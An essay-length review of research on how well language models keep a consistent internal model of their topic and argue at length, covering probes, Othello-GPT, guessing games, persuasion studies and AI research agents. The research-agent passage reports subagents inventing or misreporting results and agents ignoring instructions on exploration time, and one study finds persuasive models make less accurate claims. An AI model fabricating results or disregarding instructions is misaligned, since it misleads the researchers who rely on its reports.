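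Rare versions of a task had become much less of a problem. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words as reliably as from the first. When McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder, a difference reappeared, and o1 was better at sorting words that all began with "i" into alphabetical order than into reverse order. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that recent models still do much better on textbook probability exercises than on counterintuitive ones. This may be another case of models doing better on familiar text, although counterintuitive problems are harder for people too.

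The clearest gains were in mathematics and programming, as one would expect, since their answers are easy to check. *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, reports that o1 achieved near-perfect results on a Dutch school mathematics exam and stayed coherent in long planning tasks. *A Comparative Study on Reasoning Patterns of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024) found that o1 did better on most tasks in mathematics, coding and common sense than several methods for improving an ordinary model's answers, such as sampling many and keeping the best.

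Extended reasoning has also improved skills closer to argument. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), models collected evidence over several rounds before drawing a conclusion. With extended reasoning, more evidence raised their success rate by 40 percentage points on average, about 29 points more than with an ordinary chain of thought. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise a conclusion when new information overturns it, as an essayist must after withdrawing a premise. Most models updated correctly far more often when the new information agreed with their earlier conclusion. For Qwen3-32B, this gap on one kind of problem was 0.67 out of a possible 1, and it fell to 0.008 in thinking mode.

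But *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models from four families on 30 problems known to mislead people, and found no sign that the reasoning models were less biased. Their bias scores were slightly higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The benefits of this training evidently depend on the task, and a model that revises its beliefs well in a logic problem may not do so in other tasks.

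Essays benefit less directly because no program can check whether an essay on banning cars is correct. Developers can instead train a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two texts people would prefer. DeepSeek did this for tasks without a definite answer. But the readers in Brown and colleagues' experiment mostly overlooked the contradiction in the article about the Methodists. A reward model trained on judgements like theirs would not penalise that contradiction, and might give a higher score to an essay that only sounds well argued than to one with a better argument.

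*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) describes some models that were trained to imitate examples of independent thinking. In several cases they announced that popular opinion should not influence them, did no analysis and gave the wrong answer. The paper attributes this to imitation having taught them the language of independence without the ability. These are selected cases, but a model could similarly learn to write "however" and "it follows that" in an essay without learning the reasoning those words signal.

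If a developer rewarded something narrower, such as the absence of contradictions, a model could score well by claiming very little. An essay that said only that traffic is a complicated subject would get full marks. Even when a problem has a definite answer, checking only that answer doesn't guarantee sound steps. In Dziri and colleagues' experiment, some correct products came with faulty working. Faulty steps matter more in an essay, where they are most of what the reader came for, than in a mathematics problem, where they are a means to the answer. Any improvement in essays therefore has to come mainly from habits that models learn from checkable problems, such as rechecking earlier claims, or from judges who read more carefully than the public did in 2020.

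## Do the models hold a stable internal model of their topic?

Training can reward a language model for respecting what a text has already established, but the model needs some record of it to do so. People build such a record as they read, which psychologists call a situation model. In 1993, the psychologists Jason Albrecht and Edward O'Brien found that readers notice at once when a story conflicts with a much earlier passage, even if the new sentence fits the ones just before it. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) describes a situation model as a network of causal and other relations that connects what the text says with what the reader already knows.

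A writer can also use a situation model, updating it after every sentence and checking the next one against it. One explanation for GPT-3's failures is that it had no such model and chose words only because they went well with other words. This would explain the article about the Methodists, since a writer who kept track of who was leaving the church would have noticed that the third sentence named the wrong side.

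### Words without a world

Marcus and Davis held this view of GPT-3. In one of their prompts, a person who left clothes at the dry cleaner's yesterday and hasn't picked them up yet asks where the clothes are. GPT-3 continued, "I have a lot of clothes." Marcus and Davis took this as a failure to keep track of where things are, and concluded that GPT-3 learns only correlations between words. On their account, it wrote that the juice drinker was dead because words about death often follow phrases like "so you drink it".

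They inferred all this from GPT-3's output. But as with some of their other prompts, an odd continuation is weak evidence about what the model represented. A person who knows where the clothes are might also make an irrelevant remark.

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a more general argument in 2020. They defined meaning as a relation between language and something outside it, and argued that a system trained only on text can't learn that relation because it sees only the language. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually starts answering one of the islanders in the other's place. It handles small talk well. But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the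 octopus can't help, because it knows nothing about bears or sticks except the words.

Bender and Koller's argument is about how words connect to the world, but a consistent essay mainly needs to get the relations among the things it mentions right. Someone who had never met a Methodist could still see that the conservatives can't both leave the church and stay in it. So even if a model can't learn meaning in Bender and Koller's sense from text alone, it might still keep a usable record of who did what.

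Linguists have a precise way to describe such a record. Call a complete list of everything's properties and relations a situation. The information state after n sentences is then

Iₙ = the set of situations that are compatible with sentences 1 to n

Before the first sentence of a text, every situation is possible. Each sentence then rules some out, and a sentence about an event also changes the ones that remain. A claim is settled if it is true in all the remaining situations or false in all of them. If no situation remains, the text is contradictory.

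A model could fail to keep or use such a record in four ways. It might represent no information state, represent a wrong one, lose the right one as the text goes on, or keep the right one but not use it when writing.

### Beakers, chests and a board game

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for information states inside two much smaller models, BART and T5. In one of their examples, a key is in a chest and the text reads "You pick up the key". The chest is now empty, although no sentence states this, so the story can't go on with someone taking an apple out of the chest.

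They trained the models further on two kinds of text: instructions for draining, pouring and mixing beakers of coloured liquid, and transcripts of a text adventure game. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts an object's current state from the model's internal activity at the words for that object. They kept the probe very simple so that it could detect a state the model had already computed but couldn't compute the state itself. The table compares the probe's predictions with those of three cruder methods.

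| Basis of the prediction | Beakers right | Game objects right | Whole game situations right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Assuming that nothing has changed | 62.7% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Always guessing the commonest state | 32.4% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

T5's activity clearly contained information about how things had changed, but the record was patchy. For beakers, the probe was only about 11 percentage points more accurate on T5 than on an untrained network. It got all the beakers right only 14.3% of the time, about the rate expected if it read each of seven beakers correctly 75.5% of the time and its errors were independent (0.755⁷ ≈ 0.14). An essay makes many more than seven claims, so a record of this quality would almost always contain an error.

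*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) points out that a probe can also find information that the model never uses. To check whether T5 used the information, Li and colleagues altered its internal activity. They took two texts about the same beakers, one in which the first beaker is emptied and one in which the second is. They then copied T5's activity for the second beaker from the second text into its activity for the first text. No text had produced this combination, but it should represent both beakers as empty. T5's next instruction was possible with both beakers empty 75% of the time, compared with 38% and 29% with the unaltered activity for each text. So T5 used the representation to some extent when it wrote.

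*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* reports that adding the true state of the beakers to the training text made a language model better at predicting text and at stating what the beakers contained. If the model had already kept a full record of their contents, the addition should have made little difference.

BART and T5 also have the advantage of reading their input in both directions, so their activity at the first mention of a beaker can reflect what happens to it later. GPT-3 reads only forwards, so later text can't affect its activity at the first mention, and it has to represent every update at a later token.

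Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small GPT-style network that reads only forwards, on millions of games of the board game Othello, written as plain lists of moves. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs all over the board. The network never saw a board or the rules, but it learned to choose legal moves almost every time.

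The network might have done this by memorising which moves tend to follow which. To check, the researchers trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to read from the network's activity whether the square was empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong about fewer than 2% of the squares.

The researchers then picked a square, changed the network's activity until the probe read the opposite colour there, and let the remaining layers run. The network's predictions switched to the moves that would be legal on the altered board. If it had only memorised sequences of moves, the change should have had no systematic effect, because the list of moves was still the same. The intervention worked even for boards that can't arise in any real game, which the network can't have memorised.

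These probes were more complex than the ones Li, Nye and Andreas used, because simple ones had failed. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that simple probes work well if they are trained to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The network had represented each disc as belonging either to the player about to move or to the opponent. So when a probe fails, the network may still hold the information in a form the researcher didn't look for.

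Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the claim that training on sequences can produce only correlations between tokens. But Othello has a 64-square board and fixed rules, and the network learned only that game. OpenAI never published GPT-3's parameters, so outside researchers could judge how well it tracked a situation only from its answers. In 2023, Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster tested it with texts about boxes. Each text listed what was in every box, described objects being put in, taken out or moved, and ended with a question about what one box contained.

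GPT-3 failed to track the changes, but the GPT-3.5 models, which were trained on a lot of computer code, often succeeded. De Langis and colleagues note that training on text alone may therefore not be enough. Code may help because programs assign values to variables and change them, so predicting the next line requires keeping track of the current values. GPT-3.5 also differed from GPT-3 in other ways, but in 2024 Kim, Schuster and a colleague compared models with versions of the same models that had extra training on code. The extra code improved tracking, while extra mathematics gave no consistent benefit.

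This is the most direct evidence that GPT-3 lacked a good situation model. After Kim and Schuster trained T5 further on the box task, however, it could follow longer series of moves and track objects that weren't in that training. Next-token training on text had evidently not given GPT-3 an ability that a similar network could acquire.

### Good directions from a bad map

A model can have a representation of its subject that is wrong. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models learned to give directions that nearly always followed real streets to the destination. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from those directions contained streets that don't exist, some at impossible angles or passing over other streets.

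The bad map was hard to detect from the models' directions, which were good because most journeys use a small number of familiar patterns. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets to force detours, one model's success rate fell from nearly 100% to about 67%.

Vafa and colleagues also devised two tests that don't require drawing a map. The first checks whether a model accepts the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same junction, given the same destination. The second uses routes that lead to different junctions, where the model should accept some continuations after one route that it rejects after the other. The models did badly on these tests even though almost every turn they suggested was legal. An equivalent test for essays would give a model two openings that make the same commitments in different words and check whether it draws the same conclusions from both.

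A model trained on random journeys coped with detours much better than one trained on the shortest routes. In the same study, an Othello network trained on random games did well on these tests, while one trained on championship games did badly. Experts avoid most possible positions, so a network trained only on their games can predict moves well without learning what happens in the rest. Human writing is more like championship games than random ones, since people mostly describe ordinary situations. This may also have contributed to GPT-3's mistake about the man named Sally.

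Vafa and colleagues found a similar problem with physics in 2025. They trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' future positions very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the force acting on a planet, and looked for the formula that best matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The model's formula looked nothing like this, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas.

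The model may still have had a representation of orbits. Kepler described planetary orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them with a force, and a model that only has to predict positions doesn't need the force either. But the result shows that good predictions on familiar questions are poor evidence that a model will correctly answer a different question about the same subject. Writers have to carry what they know over to new questions when they apply a principle to a new case, such as extending an argument about cars to delivery vans.

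All of these were small transformers trained for one purpose. A large model is trained on maps, physics textbooks and many descriptions of the same facts, which should help it build a better representation. But Vafa and colleagues reported that leading language models of early 2025 also failed to recover Newton's law from a limited number of examples of orbits and forces, although these models can recite the law. Presumably they had the law in their parameters but didn't connect it with the numbers they were given.

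### A choice that exists only in words

The model's record of its topic also has to last. Anything already written stays in the context window, where the model can look it up. It is harder to retain something the writer has decided but not written down, such as the conclusion planned for an essay's last page or the particular city the writer has in mind while describing "a typical city".

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested this with guessing games. In the simplest one, the researchers told a model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. The text then had the model reply that it had thought of one. They asked whether the number was 1 and recorded the answer, then started afresh and asked about 2, and so on, with 200 tries for each number. If the model really chooses a number before the question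 and answers honestly, then

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

because exactly one of the ten questions has the answer yes, whichever number the model chose. For 11 of the 17 models in the study, the sum was 0.05 or less, which means that they said no to nearly everything. Each no is a reasonable guess, since a random number from 1 to 10 has only a 10% chance of being the one in question. But all ten can't be true.

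A sum near 1 doesn't prove that the model made a choice either. A model that had picked a number would score 1 every time, but the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 1.09 with ten numbers, 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty.

This makes sense given how a transformer produces text. The sentence "I've thought of a number" is the same whichever number the speaker has in mind, so predicting it doesn't require choosing one. If the number comes up later in a training text, the model can assign probabilities to all ten numbers at that point, so it gains nothing by settling on one earlier. The model also can't silently pick a different number each time, as a person can. Its layers do the same calculation whenever they receive the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences. Chance enters only when the decoding rule picks a token, so the model has to write something down to make a random choice.

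A number could still be present in the model's activity without appearing in the text, because attention makes activity from earlier tokens available at later ones. But ordinary training doesn't require the model to represent the number this way.

In a longer game, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini had to think of an object and answer up to 250 yes-or-no questions about its size, length, weight, density and hardness, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. A trial ended when no object could fit all the answers so far. GPT-4o got through all 250 questions in 13.5% of its 200 trials. GPT-4o mini never did in its 200 trials, and contradicted itself after 41 questions on average.

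Huang and colleagues explain this by the lack of a stored object. A player who is thinking of a cat can answer each question by comparing it with a cat. A player with no object in mind has to find an answer that is compatible with every previous answer, which gets harder as the list grows. They tested this explanation by giving GPT-4o some help:

| What the researchers gave GPT-4o | Trials without a contradiction |
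|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.5% |
| The correct order of objects by size, weight and so on | 3% |
| The name of its object at every question | 21% |
| Both | 27.5% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that keeping the object in mind is the main difficulty, but their table doesn't support this very well. When the prompt named the object at every question, GPT-4o had nothing to remember but still contradicted itself in 79% of the trials. If the risk of contradiction were the same at each question, it would be about 0.8% without help and 0.5% with both kinds of help. More than half of the risk therefore remained after the researchers removed the need for memory, so GPT-4o must also have made errors in comparing objects or errors caused by its earlier answers.

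Models do much better in another of their experiments, based on a magic trick, when they can write things down. The model thinks of four numbers, repeats them, and then moves, removes and sets aside numbers in steps that guarantee the last one left matches the one set aside. Without written steps, the best model produced matching numbers 26% of the time, and most did so less than 6% of the time. Reasoning models can write the four numbers in their chain of thought and then work through the steps. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all 150 attempts and o3-mini in 145, although o4-mini succeeded in only 54. Huang and colleagues regard writing the numbers down as a way around the problem, not a solution to it. The distinction hardly matters for an essay, because a writer can follow a plan in a notebook as well as a remembered one.

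### Plans that do last

Models sometimes keep an unwritten plan. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was active before the model wrote the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and this example is one of those successes.

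Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, examined such plans in newer Claude models with a method that can read an activity pattern as a list of words. At a given layer, let h be the model's activity, J the average effect that a small change in h has on the last layer at this and later tokens, and W the step that turns the last layer's activity into a score for each token. Leaving out a rescaling step, they calculate

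scores = W × J × h

They estimate J from a thousand texts. A word gets a high score if activity like h usually makes the model more likely to write that word at some point, even if the model isn't about to write it now.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the line "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The list already contained "fight" when the model began the second line. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "fight" with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead, so the plan had affected the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme. In another test, they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. "Orange" appeared at the top of the list when the model was halfway through writing "crookedly".

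These results are consistent with those from the guessing games. A planned rhyme affects which words can come before it, so planning the rhyme helps the model predict the next token, whereas a secret number affects nothing until someone asks about it. The model can also work out the rhyme again from the first line at every token, so the plan may last only because the model keeps recreating it. An essay's commitments could last in the same way, provided the model draws the same implications from the text so far each time.

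This store seems to be small. When Sonnet 4.5 read a long series of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the lists at any one point. When a series of animals changed to colours, the animals disappeared from the lists within a few words. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the model doesn't need to keep everything active, because it can use attention to retrieve earlier activity. But it has to retrieve an earlier claim when that claim becomes relevant. If an essay has moved on from buses to air quality, for example, the model can make a mistake by not retrieving a relevant claim about buses.

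### Noticing a contradiction and acting on it

De Langis and colleagues tested whether models that register a contradiction can also report it. They used 25 pairs of short stories, most of them from research on human readers. Both stories in a pair contain the same critical sentence, but an earlier passage differs, so the sentence fits one story and conflicts with the other. In one incoherent story, Mary is a vegetarian and later orders a cheeseburger.

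All six models in the study assigned a lower probability to the critical sentence when it conflicted with the story. The researchers measured this with perplexity (e raised to the average loss per token), which is higher when a sentence is less expected. For the largest Llama model, perplexity rose from about 6.3 to 11.7 when characters acted against their established traits. At those averages, a ten-token sentence would be roughly 500 times less likely ((11.7 / 6.3)¹⁰). A probe of the models' activity at the end of that sentence could also distinguish coherent stories from incoherent ones. The researchers then asked the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7.

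| Model | Probe correct at the critical sentence | Probe correct at the end of the story | Rating of coherent stories | Rating of incoherent stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 85% | 67% | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 94% | 82% | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 80% | 68% | 6.63 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 96% | 82% | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| R1-Distill-Llama, 8 billion (reasoning) | 85% | 60% | 6.17 | 5.97 |
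| Qwen3, 8 billion (reasoning) | 84% | 63% | 6.17 | 5.00 |

Four of the six models gave the two kinds of story nearly the same rating. Asking them for a true-or-false answer on whether a story was coherent didn't help. Being able to reason at length didn't solve the problem either. Qwen3 sometimes found fault with harmless details, such as a man who exercises both before and after his walks.

The contrast between the probe and the ratings is less striking than it looks. The researchers trained the probe on labelled examples and applied it at exactly the right place, whereas the models had to find the problem themselves. A story with one odd sentence is also mostly coherent, so 5 or 6 out of 7 may be a fair score. The study compares the models with people's reading times but not with people's ratings. The internal signal might also mean only that the sentence was surprising, and surprising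 events often make a story good. De Langis and colleagues accept that their stories can't separate surprise from contradiction.

These results suggest why a model might write consistently but judge consistency poorly, or the reverse. To keep Mary's cheeseburger out of a story, a model only has to assign it a low probability. To report the problem, it has to identify why the cheeseburger is improbable and retain that information until the end of the story. GPT-3 might therefore have held more information about its subjects than its answers to direct questions suggested.

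Gurnee and colleagues found a similar separation in Claude. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. It evidently used one representation of the language to answer questions and something else to write.

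Quizzing a model about its position may be a poor way to judge its essay. The model may answer correctly by using a representation that has little influence on the next sentence it writes.

Other experiments show that these representations affect the model's conclusions. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an internal representation of Texas, and when they replaced it with one of California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". When they replaced the model's internal representation of "spider" with one of "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, replacing the intermediate concept produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and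 Opus 4.5.

A model can also use one representation for several purposes, as we would expect if its concepts fit together. The researchers replaced the model's representation of "France" with that of "China" and asked about the country's capital, language and continent, and all the answers changed to fit China. However, across 192 tests with countries, months, animals and numbers, the replacement worked only 76 times, or 101 times when they doubled its strength. Some of the failures may come from the method, which finds only concepts with one-token names.

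Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these representations to the thoughts that people can describe, control and reason with, as opposed to the unnoticed brain activity that adjusts their posture. To find out what the representations do, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest at every token across a range of layers. Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently, and at most points in ordinary text it predicted the same next token as before. But when they removed the representations from enough layers, it could hardly answer two-step questions. Where the right continuation depended on something the text only implied, such as a botanist's nationality, it wrote something generally plausible instead.

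The damaged model writes rather like GPT-3, whose sentences were fluent but often suited the general subject better than the particular text. This resemblance doesn't prove that GPT-3 lacked these representations, but the damage shows that a model can lose much of its ability to infer things from context while its prose stays nearly intact. Fluent writing is therefore little evidence of a situation model.

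Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that their method produces a list of concepts without showing how they relate, a limit that is especially important for arguments. The words "conservatives", "leave" and "church" could appear in the list whether the conservatives were leaving the church or staying while others left.

### Which part of the explanation survives

At least some language models have an internal model of their subject. T5 had a partial one in 2021, and interventions on Claude show that recent models use theirs to draw conclusions. GPT-3's failure with the boxes suggests that it was bad at keeping track of a situation as the text described changes, though nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it represented the changes and failed to use them.

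The best-supported part of the explanation across models is that their internal representations are inaccurate. The taxi and orbit experiments show how a representation can support nearly perfect predictions and still produce wrong answers to unusual questions. They don't establish how common this is in the largest models of 2026, which learn from far more varied data than taxi routes.

It is well established that language models are poor at sticking to choices they haven't written down, at least for models up to GPT-4o without a chain of thought. This explains little of what went wrong in GPT-3's essays, because the essays usually contradicted sentences that were still in the context window. Reasoning models can write their plans in a chain of thought, but a plan can't help later if the program running the model deletes that chain before the next turn.

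The main remaining doubt about recent models is whether they use their internal representations when they write. De Langis and colleagues tested only open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and the Claude experiments mostly involved single facts, rhymes and short passages. To sustain an argument, a model would have to retrieve a commitment it made several pages earlier, compare it with the sentence it is about to write, and change that sentence if the two conflict.

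## How well do models argue at length when experts or proof checkers judge them?

Members of the public have rated speeches by language models or reported whether a conversation with one changed their minds. Researchers have reviewed models' papers on questions the researchers had spent months on, and a computer program has checked models' mathematical proofs step by step. Models' long arguments do well with the public and, since 2026, often pass the program's checks. They did worst with the researchers, who asked whether the evidence supported the conclusion.

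### Speeches, essays and debates

In 2019, IBM's Project Debater, a system that argues aloud, faced the champion debater Harish Natarajan in a debate on whether governments should subsidise preschools. Each side spoke for about ten minutes. Natarajan won over more of the audience, though most listeners said they had learned more from the machine. In 2021, Noam Slonim and colleagues at IBM compared Project Debater's opening speeches on 78 topics with those of other systems, including two based on GPT-2. Online workers rated Project Debater's speeches well above the GPT-2 ones and close to those of human experts.

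Project Debater relied heavily on people and rules to structure its speeches. It searched some 400 million newspaper articles for claims and evidence, removed duplicates, grouped the rest by theme and arranged them in an order its designers had set. People had written most of the sentences, and rules kept the speech on one side of the question. An opening speech also lasted only four minutes.

Steffen Herbold and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write essays of about 200 words on 90 topics without any such scaffolding. More than a hundred teachers rated these and pupils' essays on the same topics, and gave ChatGPT higher marks, including for logic. The pupils were a fairly weak comparison, since many weren't native speakers of English and had posted their essays on a forum to get feedback. The average over the study's seven criteria is also a poor measure of validity. If an essay reverses its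 position and loses four points for logic, its average falls by less than 0.6.

Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025), in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, point out that Project Debater used shortened formats for lay audiences. Their own system, DeepDebater, conducts full competitive policy debates by repeatedly retrieving evidence, drafting and correcting itself. They report that expert coaches, who are probably harder to please than lay audiences, preferred its arguments and evidence to human ones. But competitive debaters have to argue whichever side they are given, and both sides can't be right, so winning a debate is not much evidence for the conclusion.

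*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared recent models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a debater or a model for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The debaters chose the ten proposals and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The table shows how far each persuader moved opinion compared with a chat on an unrelated topic.

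| Persuader | Average words per reply | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 61 | 9.7 |
| AI | 294 | About 13 |
| AI held to human length and speed | 51 | About 10 |

Coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, which narrowed the gap slightly. Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies closed the gap, and Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage came from supplying more information faster. At the average reply lengths, six replies from the AI total nearly 1,800 words, compared with about 320 from a debater.

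More claims can't turn an invalid argument into a valid one. They can strengthen an argument from evidence if they are true and relevant, but persuading someone doesn't show that they were. A 2025 study by Hackenburg and others found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A model can also contradict itself without becoming less persuasive if the listener doesn't notice, and most readers of GPT-3's Methodist article didn't notice its contradiction.

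### Stories that run to thousands of words

In 2022, Kevin Yang and colleagues built Re3, a program that had GPT-3 write stories of more than 2,000 words in stages. GPT-3 first wrote a setting, characters and a short outline. For each new passage, Re3 put the relevant parts of this plan back into the prompt, along with a reminder of the story so far. It generated several continuations, kept the one that ranked best for coherence and relevance, and then checked it for contradictions about the characters.

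Readers found a coherent overall plot in more of Re3's stories than in GPT-3's unaided ones, by 14 percentage points. A second system, DOC, used a much more detailed outline and beat Re3 by 22.5 points. So some of GPT-3's drift came from having to write without notes, a second try or an editor. Those readers judged plots, though, and a story with a good plot can still contradict itself on details such as the heroine's eye colour.

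By 2024, models could read very long texts but rarely wrote more than about 2,000 words at once. Yushi Bai and colleagues traced this limit to the example answers used in training, which were hardly ever longer. They trained a model on 6,000 additional examples of up to 32,000 words, and it then wrote more than 10,000 words on request. A language model graded most of the results, so the study is better evidence that the model can write at length than that its long texts are coherent.

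In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a range of models write long stories and used an automated checker to find contradictions. The checker must cite the text behind each contradiction it reports, so a person can verify it. The models often contradicted facts, character traits and the rules of their invented worlds. Errors about facts and time were the most common, and they tended to appear around the middle of a story.

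If each mistake made the next more likely, we would expect contradictions to cluster towards the end of a story, where there is also more earlier text to contradict. Li and colleagues' finding doesn't fit this prediction well. But endings may introduce fewer new facts, and errors spread evenly through a story would also have an average position in the middle.

Contradictions were also more common in passages with high entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

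H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

In the first section's example, where "not" had 60% and three other tokens shared the rest, the entropy is about 1.03 nats. If "not" had 97% and the others 1% each, it would be 0.17. A writing program could therefore use entropy to decide which passages to recheck. It would get many false alarms, because entropy is also high when a model is naming a new character and any of fifty names would work.

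### Two research papers

A research paper has to be consistent, as a story does, but it also has to support its conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. An agent here is a model that can run programs, search the web and delegate work to copies of itself. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as if for a leading AI conference.

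They rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. People had helped only in general ways, by repairing a fault in the software that ran the agents, extending the deadline by a day and asking for a more readable rewrite.

The agents repaired broken computing environments themselves, ran hundreds of experiments and discarded attractive claims when the results contradicted them. In five cases a subagent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught all five. The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

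The argument failed at the step from the experiments to the conclusion. One question was how to detect when new tabular data differ from the data a model was built for, perhaps using signals from inside the model. The agent tried six signals, found that none worked and argued that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". Six failures are some reason for pessimism if the signals were well chosen, but the agent had designed them itself and tested them mainly on artificial changes to the data.

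The agent's own reviewer had made the same objection. Each agent could send its paper to a copy of the model that saw only the finished text, and these reviews found many of the faults that the experts later found:

| Original authors' objection | Agent's own final review |
|---|---|
| The paper leaps from a few failed signals to a general conclusion | Failure of six hand-designed statistics doesn't establish that there is no advantage |
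| The personality traits in the study look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the easiest possible case |
| One measure is weak and possibly circular | A fixed word list may measure the topic instead of wordiness |
| The hedging obscures what the agent did and found | A 40-line block of hedges argues with hypothetical reviewers |

None of these self-reviews recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims rather than starting again. The agent working on tables had ruled out all six of its approaches by the fourteenth hour of what was then a 120-hour schedule, and it never tried another. The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Saparov and He saw something similar in GPT-3's short proofs, where most failures began with a valid step that didn't help prove the conclusion.

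Both agents also did not follow instructions about how long to explore, and both papers exceeded the page limit. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this partly to how the software condensed the agent's earlier work when the context window filled up. Losing commitments in a summary is an old problem, and it persists here even though the model has far more memory than GPT-3.

The study is small and has some built-in bias. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Several of the researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The agents also had to submit a paper, even if they had found nothing worth reporting. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they again saw too few data, no original contribution and poor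 use of the budget. But they didn't test the strongest models of late 2026. The self-reviews may also be less impressive than the table suggests, because a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected these two papers.

### What a proof checker verifies

Mathematicians can have a program check an argument if they write it in a formal language such as Lean. The argument about cars from the first section looks like this in Lean:

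`example (BusesReplace NoBan : Prop) (h1 : ¬BusesReplace → NoBan) (h2 : ¬BusesReplace) : NoBan := h1 h2`

The first bracket introduces two claims, that buses can replace cars and that the city should not ban cars. Premise h1 is that if buses cannot replace cars, the city should not ban cars, and h2 is that buses cannot replace cars. The conclusion comes after the last colon, and the proof is just "h1 h2", which applies the first premise to the second. Lean accepts this proof, but it would reject any attempt to derive a ban from the same two premises, however well written.

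Lean works the same way on a proof with a hundred thousand steps. Every premise is explicit, and an early result keeps the same meaning throughout. Lean can't check whether the buses really are full or whether "NoBan" stands for what the prose says it does. In pure mathematics, the truth of the premises is mostly not a problem, because they are definitions and accepted axioms, but the formal terms can still fail to match the prose.

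Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that a model can turn a flawed written proof into a valid formal one. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The theorem is true, but their proof deliberately used the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. Astra's Lean proof used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in which neither factor is negative when x is at least −1. Lean accepted this proof, but the written proof it was meant to translate was still wrong.

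Something similar happened with a much longer argument. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and published a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues found that the two differ. For example, one bound in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives (rates of change) of a function, while the nearest Lean result requires five, so it is weaker. Another bound differs in its statement and its proof.

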